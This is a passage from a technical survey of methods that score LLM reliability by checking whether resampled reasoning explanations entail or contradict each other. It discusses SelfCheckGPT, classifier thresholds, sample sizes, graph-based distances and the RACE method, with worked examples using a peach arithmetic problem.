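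Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied entailment to resamples and went back to whole passages. Their method takes each sentence r of a response and uses each full resample S as the premise. It then computes

P(contradict | r, S) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)]

where z_c and z_e are the classifier's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. Averaging over the resamples gives a score for the sentence, and a high score suggests that the model made the sentence up.

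The test used 238 passages about people that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, with 20 resamples each. Annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random scores equals the share of sentences being sought. The method scored 92.5 percent at finding sentences with errors, against 73.0 for random scores, and 66.1 percent at finding accurate sentences, against 27.0. On the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that weren't entirely invented, it scored 45.2 percent, against 29.7.

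The formula leaves out the neutral label, which makes it unreliable when a resample doesn't mention what a sentence is about. If the classifier gives 0.02 to entailment, 0.95 to neutral and 0.03 to contradiction, the formula returns 0.03/0.05, or 0.6, as though a contradiction were more likely than not. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements, includes a version that keeps all three labels and would return 0.03 in this case.

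That version also scores a response by its worst sentence, whereas Manakul and colleagues average the sentence scores in a passage. With the hand labels, B contradicts A3 and C supports it, so A3 scores 0.5 and the other two sentences in A score 0. The average for A is 0.17 and the maximum is 0.5.

### Whole passages or best-matching sentences?

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote biographies and short factual texts about science and geography, with ten resamples for each. A language model then graded every sentence against Wikipedia. Bouchard and colleagues scored each sentence both against each full resample and against the most similar sentence in each resample.

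On the biographies, full resamples did better than the sentence-to-sentence method for all five models, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72 against 0.62 to 0.70. On the other texts, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other for four models, and full resamples led by 0.02 for the fifth. These are each method's best results, chosen from five ways of scoring a pair for the sentence-to-sentence method and three for full resamples. A poor choice of classifier output is therefore unlikely to explain why the sentence-to-sentence method did worse.

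Matching sentence to sentence also takes more comparisons than matching against full resamples. With ten resamples and about five sentences per text, it takes 250 comparisons instead of 50. Requiring entailment in both directions doubles the 250 to 500.

These results favor whole passages, but they come from biographies, which list facts that need not depend on each other, such as a birthplace and a birth date. In an arithmetic explanation, later sentences depend on earlier ones, and a passage such as B contains both the correct starting facts and a conclusion that conflicts with them. The biographies offer little evidence about how a classifier handles a premise that contradicts itself.

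Bouchard and colleagues also used a language model to split sentences into single claims. This would separate the merged steps in C1 into "Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven" and "Jake has 17 peaches", so C would match A completely under every rule in the table. On the biographies, comparing claims with full resamples gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79. The gain over sentences can't be credited entirely to splitting, because the grader was also judging smaller units. A sentence with four true facts and one false one counts as wrong, while four of its five claims count as right.

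Two other findings are relevant to the choices made in SelfCheckGPT and *OpenHalDet*. When the researchers compared claims with full resamples, the plain entailment probability did better than a version without the neutral label in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Scoring a text by its worst unit instead of its average lowered the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17. The second result may not carry over to reasoning, because a wrong subtraction makes the final answer wrong, whereas a wrong date in a biography leaves the other facts intact.

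### Matching each sentence only once

Under the rules so far, one sentence of a resample can match several sentences of the original. In the third row of the table, C1 matches both A1 and A2, but under a one-to-one rule it could match only one of them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use such a rule to study language models that judge which of two responses is better. They compare the reasons a model gives for its choice with reasons written by human experts. A second language model scores each pair of reasons from 0 to 1, and the program picks the set of pairs with the highest total, using each reason at most once:

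S_total = max_π Σ_(i,j)∈π s_ij

Here π is a set of pairs and s_ij is the score for human reason i and model reason j. Dividing the total by the number of human reasons gives the share of them that the model recovered. According to the paper, the restriction stops one broad model reason from matching several human ones.

Suppose a model's first reason scores 0.9 with one human reason and 0.8 with another, while its second reason scores 0.7 with the first human reason and 0 with the second. If reasons can be reused, the model's first reason matches both human reasons, for a total of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. If each reason can be used only once, taking the highest-scoring pair first leaves only the pair that scores 0, for a total of 0.9. The best one-to-one assignment uses the other two pairs, for a total of 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

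A one-to-one rule lowers C's score in the third row of the table from 1.00 to 0.67, because C1 can match A1 or A2 but not both. C then ties with B, although C1 isn't vague. C1 contains more than either sentence it matches, and the rule penalizes it for being concise.

The direction of entailment determines which sentences collect extra matches. If A's sentences must follow from the resample's, a dense sentence such as C1 gains the most, while a vague one such as "Steven has some peaches" gains nothing because it entails none of A's sentences. If the resample's sentences must follow from A's, the vague sentence matches both A1 and A3 because it follows from each. A one-to-one limit is a sensible protection against vague sentences in the second case, but in the first it mostly penalizes merged steps.

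With mutual entailment, the limit rarely matters because two sentences equivalent to a third are usually equivalent to each other. The limit therefore applies only when an explanation repeats itself. C's scores of 0.40 and 0.33 in the table differ only because their divisors differ. Repetition has a larger effect. If A stated its opening sentence three times, its CoTA with B would rise from 0.67 to 6/8, or 0.75. The one-to-one score would fall to 2/5, or 0.40, because there would still be only two pairs and the longer list would have five sentences.

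Judging models by their reasons revealed differences that didn't show in their choices. In one example, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini preferred the same response as the human expert, but o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons and o3-mini gave none. However, those scores use the expert's reasons as an outside standard, which resampling the same model can't provide.

### Keeping the steps in order

None of the rules so far considers the order of the sentences. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose one that does, as part of a larger composite score. It begins by splitting each explanation into single claims and putting numbers, units and variable names into a standard form. The distance between two claims c and c′ is

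d(c, c′) = 1 − ½[p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

where p(c ⇒ c′) is the classifier's probability that c entails c′. Two paraphrases have a distance near 0, two unrelated claims have a distance near 1, and a pair with entailment in only one direction is at about 0.5.

The program then aligns the two lists to minimize their total distance. Each matched pair adds its own distance to the total, and each unmatched claim adds 1. Matches may not cross, so if the second claim of one list matches the third of the other, the third claim of the first list can only match the fourth or a later one. Dividing the total by the length of the longer list gives a distance between 0 and 1. Spell checkers use a similar procedure to count the letter edits needed to turn one word into another.

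If we treat the hand labels as probabilities of 0 or 1, A and B match on their first two claims and differ on the last, so their distance is 1/3 and their agreement is 0.67. If C keeps its two sentences, the best alignment pairs A1 with C1 at a distance of 0.5, leaves A2 unmatched, which counts as 1, and pairs A3 with C2 at a distance of 0. The total is 1.5, and dividing by three gives a distance of 0.5, so A and C have an agreement of 0.50. Splitting C1 into its two claims raises their agreement to 1.

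So the rule still depends on a good split into claims. It also uses only entailment probabilities, so it scores a contradiction the same as an irrelevant claim. Replacing "Steven has 28" with "Steven has 6" gets a penalty of 1, as does replacing it with a remark about the weather.

The ban on crossing matches can lower the agreement score when a resample only reorders the same facts. A resample that states A2, then A1, then A3 has the same reasoning as A, but an alignment can't match both of the swapped sentences. The lowest possible total penalty is 2, so the distance is 2/3 and the agreement is 0.33, half the score of B, which gets the sum wrong. Order matters when a step uses an earlier result, but the two facts in the peach problem can come in either order.

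Shukla and colleagues avoid the direct comparison with B in another way, by comparing only explanations that reach the most common answer. A and C would count, and B would be excluded. They then average the distances over every remaining pair and subtract the result from 1. This separates agreement between reasons from agreement between answers, whereas CoTA combines the two. It also means the score describes the model's behavior on a question, not the quality of any one explanation.

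The paper describes a planned study of two sets of math problems, with 16 resamples per question, and has no results yet. One hypothesis is that this measure will catch cases where the answers agree but the reasons are flawed, which the spread of answers can't reveal. One caveat in the paper is that two different proofs can support the same answer.

### Comparing reasoning as a graph

The approach that Da and colleagues take is appealing because a graph can record which steps depend on which without forcing independent steps into a sequence. In a graph of A, the question leads separately to A1 and A2, and both lead to A3, so swapping A1 and A2 doesn't change the graph.

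They obtain the graph from the model with three prompts:

1. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer.
2. It answers each one briefly.
3. It links the answers into a path from the question to the result, following examples in the prompt.

Each answer becomes a node, and each sub-question becomes the label of an edge. In the paper's example, the question is what season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. Two branches establish where each country lies, meet at a node for the fact that they are in opposite hemispheres, and continue to a node about the tilt of the Earth. The sample output in the prompt ends with the wrong season, summer.

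An ordinary resample is an explanation that the model writes along with its answer. This procedure instead scores new text that the model writes to fit a format, which a user who received the original explanation would never see. The method also requires the model to follow the format. Phi-4 and the smaller Llama model, Llama 3 8B, were the least successful at producing a complete path from question to result.

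The distance between two graphs measures how much one must change to become the other. BERT, an older language model, turns the text of every node and edge into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. Replacing one node with another adds 1 minus their cosine similarity to the distance. Deleting a node adds 1 minus its average similarity to the other nodes in its graph, so removing a distinctive step adds more than removing a near-duplicate. Edges follow the same rules. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one assignment, finds the matching with the smallest total.

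This calculation uses cosine similarity rather than entailment. Cosine similarity is a poor substitute where numbers matter because, as Shukla and colleagues point out, it can rate contradictory claims as similar. Suppose "Steven has 28 peaches" and "Steven has 6 peaches" have a similarity of 0.95, and a typical step has an average similarity of 0.6 to the rest of its graph. The penalty is then 0.05 for getting the answer wrong and 0.40 for leaving out a step.

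The formulas also use less of the graph than the name suggests. The costs depend on the texts of the nodes and edges, not on which nodes an edge joins. Under the formulas as written, two graphs with the same texts but different connections would have a distance of zero.

The last step has a further problem. Da and colleagues measure uncertainty by the variance of the distances between all pairs of graphs, but variance measures how unequal the distances are, not how large. If a model gives ten explanations that all differ from one another by 0.8, the variance is 0. If another model gives two explanations five times each, with a distance of 0.8 between the two, some distances are 0 and others 0.8, and the variance is about 0.16. The model with ten different explanations would therefore be scored as more certain. Counting the zero distance between each graph and itself raises the first variance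 to 0.06 but doesn't change the order. The average distance would rank the two models correctly.

In the early-answering experiments described earlier, Da and colleagues compared this graph score with CoTA and three other baselines. They wanted a negative correlation with faithfulness, and the graph score's was the most negative in six of the ten combinations of model and dataset, though they describe their method as consistently better. With its sign reversed, CoTA did best in two combinations, Phi-4 on GSM8K and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. In the second of these, the graph score's correlation was only −0.22.

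In the remaining two combinations, the best score was a simpler baseline that takes the variance of an entailment classifier's results on whole explanations. This baseline also produced the strongest correlation in the comparison, but in the wrong direction. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.48 on BoolQ, so groups of questions with more varied entailment scores had *higher* measured faithfulness. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model relies more on its written steps, and varies them more, when a question is hard. But that reading is uncertain because higher variance doesn't always mean that the explanations were further apart.

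## Thresholds, sample size and the classifier's own errors

The hand labels for the peach explanations were yes or no for every pair of sentences. A real classifier returns a probability, and the *match threshold* is how high that probability must be for the pair to count as a match. A user applies the acceptance threshold later, to the final agreement score, to decide whether to trust the answer.

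### Two thresholds

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.62 that C1 ("Taking 11 from Steven's peaches leaves Jake's 17") entails A1 ("Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven"), and more than 0.9 to the matches for A2 and A3. At a match threshold of 0.5, all three of A's sentences count as entailed by a sentence of C, so the coverage is 1.00. At 0.9, only two do, and the coverage is 0.67. A user who accepts scores of 0.8 and above would trust the answer at the 0.5 threshold and reject it at 0.9, although the explanations and the classifier are the same.

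An acceptance threshold set for one match threshold therefore doesn't carry over to another. Setting a match threshold requires pairs of sentences that people have labeled, while setting an acceptance threshold requires questions with known answers. Some methods choose the acceptance threshold to guarantee a limit on the error rate, as a later section describes. Tuning the match threshold on known answers is also possible, but it would favor the cutoff that best separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the matched sentences say the same thing.

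Published match thresholds vary. Da and colleagues use 0.7. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) merges two short answers when a language model's probability that they are the same is at least 0.5. Taking the classifier's top label is looser still, because entailment can be the top label with a probability of 0.40 if neutral has 0.35 and contradiction 0.25.

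Thresholds cause a further problem for methods that sort answers into clusters. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that these methods assume equivalence is transitive, meaning that if the first answer matches the second and the second matches the third, the first also matches the third. Probabilities can violate this assumption. The first two pairs might pass the threshold at 0.62 while the last fails at 0.30, and the clusters would then depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. Scores that compare sentences pair by pair avoid this problem.

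### Yes-or-no matches and averaged probabilities

Averaging the probabilities of the best matches removes the need for a match threshold. For A1, A2 and A3, probabilities of 0.62, 0.98 and 0.95 give an average of 0.85. Small changes in probability then have small effects on the score. If the probability for one of the three sentences drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the average falls by less than 0.01, whereas coverage at a match threshold of 0.5 falls by 0.33.

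Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, score machine-written explanations of product recommendations with the same best-match average as Laban and colleagues, comparing each statement in an explanation with statements from the user's own review. A second version subtracts the probability of contradiction before it takes the highest value, but a contradiction can still leave the score unchanged. For example, B3 ("Steven has 17 − 11 = 6") contradicts A3, which gives −1, but B1 and B2 are neutral toward A3, which gives 0. The highest value is therefore 0, the same as if B3 were also neutral.

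The choice between averaging and counting matters only if the classifier often returns middling probabilities, like the invented 0.62. The outputs that Tanneru and colleagues plotted for their arithmetic datasets clustered near 0 and 1. With such outputs, the two methods give similar results, and almost any match threshold selects the same pairs. But the plots don't cover the two commonsense datasets, and a classifier can be confident and wrong.

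### Five classifiers with nearly identical scores

Tanneru and colleagues got nearly identical scores with five classifiers (RoBERTa, BART-large and three sizes of DeBERTa). Their evidence is a set of box plots for the arithmetic datasets.

A box plot shows how scores are spread over a whole dataset, but not which question got which score, so two classifiers could give their high scores to different questions and still produce the same plot. The paper also doesn't compare any of the five classifiers with human labels.

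Even agreement on every question wouldn't show that the classifiers are right. If two classifiers each misjudged whether a pair matches 10 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18 percent of pairs. If they almost never disagree, either both are almost always right or they make the same mistakes.

Models this similar could plausibly make the same mistakes. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) tested six classifiers from the RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa families, all trained on MultiNLI. Their accuracy was 87 to 91 percent on new pairs from MultiNLI, but 27 to 39 percent on the third part of ANLI, a collection that people wrote to fool such classifiers. Random guessing among the three labels would give about 33 percent.

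Agreement is stronger evidence for a label when the judges differ from each other. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) had language models from several companies label 279 sentence pairs based on abstracts in category theory, a branch of mathematics. The first five models averaged 83 percent accuracy. All five agreed on 163 pairs, and there their shared label was good evidence of the human one, matching it for 155 pairs, or 95 percent.

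Earlier work on semantic entropy found that switching between ready-made methods of comparing answers made little difference. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that this happened because none of those methods suited the task, not because the choice is unimportant.

### How many resamples

An agreement score also depends on which resamples the model happens to produce. If the agreement between an explanation and a single resample has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over n resamples has a standard error of 0.2/√n. That is about 0.09 for five resamples, 0.06 for ten and 0.04 for twenty.

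Sampling error matters most near the acceptance threshold. Suppose an explanation would average 0.75 over unlimited resamples and the threshold is 0.70. If the errors follow a bell curve, the score will fall below the threshold about 29 percent of the time with five resamples and about 13 percent of the time with twenty.

The effect on ranking is smaller. In the earlier example, the average scores of correct and wrong answers differed by 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, which gave an AUROC of about 0.75. If that spread already includes the noise from five resamples, unlimited resamples would raise the AUROC only to about 0.77, because most of the spread comes from real differences between questions.

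Tanneru and colleagues report that average scores on two datasets stayed about the same however many resamples they drew, but this doesn't show that five are enough for a single question. The expected average doesn't depend on the number of resamples, and averaging over 100 questions reduces the noise from 0.09 for one question to 0.009.

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu used three runs per question in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) to save money. They say three is the minimum for measuring agreement between runs, and that it is enough to detect large instability but not to estimate consistency precisely. With three runs, the share of pairs of runs with the same answer can only be 0, 1/3 or 1.

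Small samples also make the model look more certain than it is, because they miss rare answers and so lower the estimated semantic entropy. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, the true entropy is 0.33. Five samples contain no London 59 percent of the time, which gives an estimated entropy of 0. Averaged over all possible draws of five, the estimate is 0.22.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this bias with five models of up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, using the entropy from 100 samples as the reference. Their correction draws on ecology, where biologists estimate how many species a survey has missed. If n samples contain k distinct meanings, and f₁ of those meanings occur only once, the estimated number of meanings is

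kn / (n − f₁)

If ten samples contain four meanings, two of which occur only once, the estimate is 40/8 = 5 meanings, so one is probably still unseen. McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with a second estimate based on entailment probabilities. With ten samples, the corrected entropy was closer to the reference than the usual entropy was in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

Averaged scores such as CoTA don't have this bias. Using few resamples makes them noisy, but not systematically too high or too low. Taking more resamples doesn't remove classifier errors, however, because a classifier that misclassifies a certain kind of sentence will do so in every new resample too.

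### Where classifiers go wrong

A missed match lowers an agreement score and a false match raises it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes equivalent errors in clustering answers: wrongly splitting a cluster lowers the measured confidence, and wrongly merging two raises it. The peach problem can illustrate most of the causes of these errors.

| Problem | Example | Effect on agreement |
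|---|---|---|
| A pronoun needs earlier context | "He has 28" and "Steven has 28" | Lower |
| The same pronoun refers to different people | "He has 17", about Jake in one run and Steven in another | Higher |
| The premise exceeds the input limit | The classifier never reads the step that supports the hypothesis | Lower |
| A claim draws on several sentences | C1 checked against A1 alone | Lower |
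| One text is much longer than the other | "It's 28" and "The number of peaches that Steven has is indeed 28" | Lower |
| Rewording changes the label | "Jake has 11 fewer" becomes "Jake is 11 short of Steven" | Either |
| Two expressions are equal but look different | 17 + 11 and 11 + 17 | Lower |

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran into several of these problems when they used a RoBERTa classifier to check claims against their source sentences. The classifier labeled the claim "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998" neutral given the source sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998", because nothing in the source sentence identifies "it". The classifier disagreed with the researchers' hand labels on 32 of 80 claims.

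Adding the question and the surrounding text to the premise reduced the disagreements to 12. But the longer premise often exceeded the classifier's limit of 512 tokens, so the software cut it short. The classifier also had trouble with claims that combined information from several places.

Comparisons between single sentences rarely reach that limit, but comparisons with whole explanations can. Software failures can also be hard to see in the results. When a classifier call fails, Şenol and colleagues' pipeline records "neutral". Their score counts contradictions between neighboring steps, so a failed call makes the reasoning look more coherent. In a score that counts matches, the same failure would lower agreement.

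A classifier's sensitivity to rewording is a serious problem for this use, because resampled explanations are largely rewordings of each other. Arakelyan and colleagues took pairs that a classifier had labeled correctly and had a language model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept only paraphrases that the classifier itself judged equivalent to the original, and human annotators agreed with 99 of the 100 judgments they checked. Even so, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the label for 12.9 percent of the MultiNLI pairs and 23.7 percent of pairs from other datasets. Over half of these changes were to the opposite label, if every change from neutral is counted as such.

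These rates count a pair if at least one of its five paraphrases causes a change. For a single paraphrase of a MultiNLI pair, the rate must be between 2.6 percent, if no pair has more than one change, and 12.9 percent, if all five paraphrases of every affected pair cause a change.

Şenol and colleagues' results suggest that arithmetic is particularly difficult for the classifier. DeepSeek-V3 answered 90 percent of their GSM8K questions correctly, yet a small DeBERTa classifier labeled about 32 percent of the model's pairs of neighboring steps as contradictions. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-2 answered only 24 percent correctly but had a lower contradiction rate, also 24 percent, perhaps partly because one-sentence responses automatically get a perfect score. All seven models had higher contradiction rates on GSM8K than on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions.

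Most of the contradictions flagged in DeepSeek's solutions are probably classifier errors. A solution might state that a farmer has 16 eggs and later that she has 9 left. These statements conflict only if they describe the same moment. The paper found almost no correlation between coherence and correctness (r = −0.08) and treats this as evidence that the two are separate properties. But a classifier that often misreads arithmetic would also produce a weak correlation, and the paper doesn't check the labels by hand.

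Classifiers do better on short factual answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) used Claude 4.5, with a human review of Claude's judgments, to audit the clusters that a large DeBERTa classifier produced, and found them 94 percent accurate. Most errors were failures to match different ways of saying "I don't know".

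Hoche and colleagues report much worse results on harder cases. They tested classifiers on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much wordier than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. The two findings are compatible because the audit covered typical answers, while this test selected pairs likely to cause errors. Explanations vary in length more than short answers do, so the 94 percent figure is probably too high for them.

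Errors do less harm if they affect all questions equally. Suppose a classifier misses 20 percent of true matches and wrongly matches 5 percent of the other sentences. Explanations whose resamples repeat every step would score 0.80, and those whose resamples repeat half the steps would score about 0.43. These scores are too low, but they are in the right order, and a lower acceptance threshold would compensate. But if the classifier misses 60 percent of the matches in explanations full of pronouns, one whose resamples repeat every step would score 0.40. It would rank below a clearly worded explanation whose resamples repeat only half the steps, and no acceptance threshold can correct that order.

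### Language models as judges

A language model given the question and the full explanation can replace the classifier. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a prompt for GPT-4o, and its answers differed from their labels on 5 of the 80 claims. The fairest comparison is with the classifier that also had the context, which differed on 12, so GPT-4o's advantage is modest for a sample this small.

In three of the five cases, GPT-4o accepted a claim that the text didn't support. For example, it accepted that the Curiosity rover belongs to NASA, which is true but wasn't in the text. A judge that uses outside facts could raise agreement scores by supplying a step that an explanation left out.

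Other evidence favors classifiers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained one on 1,000 pairs of responses that people had labeled as equivalent or not. The classifier accepts up to 8,192 tokens, which removes most of the length problem. On 100 new pairs, it agreed with the human labels 78 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4o or OpenAI's o1-mini. It may have done better partly because it learned those annotators' standards, which the language models had no chance to learn.

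The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. On reviews of sports products, Kabongo and Guigue found that the recommendation system XRec had the highest precision of six systems when a language model was the judge and the lowest when a classifier was. The judge wasn't the only difference, because the language model checked each statement against a full explanation while the classifier checked it against single statements. Without human labels, we also can't tell which ranking is right.

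Language models also make errors on mathematical text. The ten that de Paiva and colleagues tested were 71 to 91 percent accurate and did worst on neutral pairs. Meta's Llama 3 labeled 35 percent of the neutral pairs as contradictions and 16 percent as entailments. Only the false entailments would raise a score that counts matches. In one example, the models ignored a condition and treated a statement about "the nilpotent case" as contradicting a general statement that didn't mention that case. The sentences were about abstract mathematics and the models are now old, so current models may well do better on an arithmetic problem about peaches.

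The main drawback is the amount of computation, since matching sentence to sentence can take hundreds of comparisons per explanation. A small classifier can process them in batches, but Kabongo and Guigue say that pairwise comparison at scale takes a prohibitive amount of computation with language models. Checking each sentence against a whole resample takes fewer comparisons. For short answers, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group and reads the probability that the model's first word is "yes". This takes a few dozen short passes per question but requires access to the model's probabilities.

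### Rewriting, retraining and symbolic checks

Another remedy is to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, turning "He has 28" into "Steven has 28 peaches". Metropolitansky and Larson built a system called Claimify that does this in three steps:

1. A language model keeps only the parts of a sentence that someone could verify.
2. It resolves ambiguous references from the context, or discards the sentence if it can't.
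3. It splits the result into claims that stand alone.

With their settings, the first two steps generate three outputs each for every sentence, and the last generates one. An original explanation and five resamples, with five sentences each, could need up to 210 outputs before any comparison begins.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. In a related test, GPT-4o added as much context as possible to individual claims, and the researchers found 76 of 80 results acceptable. Three of the four failures contained information that wasn't in the original text. If a rewriter adds the same missing fact to every explanation, it will create agreement that wasn't in the original explanations from the model under study.

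Hoche and colleagues instead trained a new model to compare answers. They sampled answers from a Llama model, had another language model mark them right or wrong, and trained an encoder to place right answers close to each other and far from wrong ones. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, their best method had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. It also takes less compute to run, because it processes each answer once rather than every pair of answers.

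This training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for short answers like "Paris", but two correct explanations can give different reasons. An encoder trained this way on explanations would learn to treat any two correct explanations as equivalent, so it would no longer measure whether the model repeats its reasons.

A program can check directly whether two formulas are equal. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact text matching treats −√2 + 1 and 1 − √2 as different answers. The paper used a language model to find such cases and then verified them by hand. Algebra software could confirm that these two expressions are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result to zero, which takes almost no compute.

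It is harder to extract the formula from a sentence and work out which quantity it describes. A symbolic check also can't tell whether a formula fits the question. The arithmetic in "Steven has 17 − 11 = 6" is correct, but subtraction is the wrong operation. The software could establish that this sentence and "Steven has 17 + 11 = 28" give different totals, but not which is right.

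## Contradictions between a main reasoning trace and its resamples

Most of the explanations discussed so far are a few sentences long. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce far longer ones. Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Denoiser*, found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote an average of 66 steps for factual questions and 254 for programming problems. They also had the steps of its solutions to competition math problems labeled, and 73 percent were irrelevant or repeated later. A score that compares such traces directly would mostly reflect these irrelevant or repeated steps.

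*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduced RACE, which shortens each trace, then looks for contradictions instead of matches. The results suggest that comparing explanations provides some information that comparing answers does not, but it's hard to tell how much, because the shortened explanations contain the answers.

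### How RACE computes its score

RACE scores one answer at a time:

1. The model answers the question once, taking the likeliest token at each step. This produces the main trace and the main answer.
2. The model answers five more times at a temperature of 1.
3. A second model, the extractor, cuts each trace down to the steps that lead to its answer.
4. An entailment classifier estimates the probability that each main step contradicts each shortened resample, taken as a whole.
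5. RACE averages these probabilities over the resamples and then over the steps, giving more weight to steps that seem to matter more to the answer.
6. It adds three other signals to the result.

The explanation signal from the fifth step is

S = Σ_j w_j [(1/N) Σ_i δ(c_j, C_i)]

where c_j is a main step, C_i is one of the N shortened resamples, δ is the probability of contradiction, and the weights w_j sum to one. A high value means that the explanations conflict, so this scale runs in the opposite direction to an agreement score.

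Suppose explanation A of the peach problem is the main trace, and one of five resamples subtracts and gets 6. The classifier gives a probability of 0.95 that this resample contradicts A3 ("Steven has 17 + 11 = 28") and 0.05 for every other comparison. The average probabilities are 0.05 for A1 and A2, and 0.23 for A3. The signal is 0.16 with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and would be 0.11 with equal weights.

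The weights come from attention, the mechanism in a language model that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. RACE runs the extractor on the question, the main steps and the main answer, then averages the attention from the answer's tokens to each step. Because the attention comes from the extractor, RACE also works on models whose internals are hidden, but the weights reflect each step's importance to the extractor rather than to the model that wrote the trace.

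The other three signals are:

- *Answer uncertainty*, a variant of semantic entropy that groups the sampled answers by the similarity of their embeddings and also takes account of how similar the answers within each group are.
- *Alignment*, which measures how uncertain the extractor is about each token of the sampled answers after reading the main steps.
- *Coherence*, the share of names and other entities in the full main trace that are missing from the shortened one.

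Wang and colleagues motivate the sum with an identity from information theory. The joint uncertainty about the reasoning R and the answer A, given the question Q, is H(R|Q) + H(A|Q) − I(R, A|Q), where the last term measures how much information the reasoning and answer share. The signals are only loose proxies for these terms. For example, a contradiction probability can't exceed 1, while the ordinary entropy of five different answers is 1.61. The signal that varies most has the most influence on the sum, even though the formula appears to treat the signals equally.

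### What happens to an omitted step

Suppose a resample consists only of "Steven has 28 peaches". It supports A3, doesn't mention the facts in A1 and A2, and contradicts nothing in A. A therefore scores one out of three if we count entailed steps, but zero, the best possible score, if we count contradicted steps.

Counting contradictions suits questions that have several sound solutions, since two different correct explanations shouldn't contradict each other. But an empty or vague resample also looks perfectly consistent. Counting entailments instead treats a missing step as a disagreement.

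In practice, RACE doesn't treat omissions as neutral, because it uses the same classifier as SelfCheckGPT. This classifier was trained on all three labels, but the released version has no neutral output, according to its Hugging Face page, *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*. It therefore divides all the probability between entailment and contradiction, even when neither fits. As with SelfCheckGPT, an omitted step can get a high contradiction score although nothing conflicts with it, so the omission adds noise when it should add almost nothing.

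### The extractor

Wang and colleagues built the extractor by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 examples. They started with a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and had a small DeepSeek model write a trace and an answer for each. A larger Qwen model then wrote six summaries of each trace. They kept a summary only if it passed three filters:

1. The larger model, given the question and the summary, reached the same answer as the original trace.
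2. The summary was in the shorter half of those remaining and had the fewest steps.
3. The classifier gave every step a probability above 0.9 of following from the original trace.

The first filter checks for the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. The extractor is also instructed to keep errors, which is essential because correcting them would make wrong answers look well supported.

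The extractor can still remove signs of doubt. In the example in its instructions, a model is asked whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Its reasoning trace identifies Wood as American, but also includes a remark that it isn't 100 percent sure and the idea of double-checking. The summary first describes Wood as "likely" from the US, but its next step lists both men as American without qualification. If the resamples contained similar hesitation, their summaries could agree with this confident statement, and the explanation signal would miss the doubt.

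The last step of that summary restates the answer, so when two traces reach different answers, their last steps will usually contradict each other. The explanation signal therefore also measures disagreement between answers. The weights probably amplify this, since attention from the answer to a sentence that repeats it is likely to be high.

### Results on factual questions

The main tests used six reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, three small models distilled from it, GLM-Z1-9B and QwQ-32B. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, HotpotQA and SQuAD. Only SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compared each main answer with the answer key.

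RACE had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, with scores from 0.72 to 0.91. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE scored 0.77 and semantic entropy 0.80. These results exclude questions where the model didn't finish its main trace within 2,048 tokens. Those questions were probably harder than average, so the results may be a poor guide to how well RACE works when a model struggles longest.

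For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the paper also reports how well the signals work separately for five of the models:

| Signals used | DeepSeek distilled, 7B | DeepSeek distilled, 8B | DeepSeek distilled, 14B | GLM-Z1-9B | QwQ-32B |
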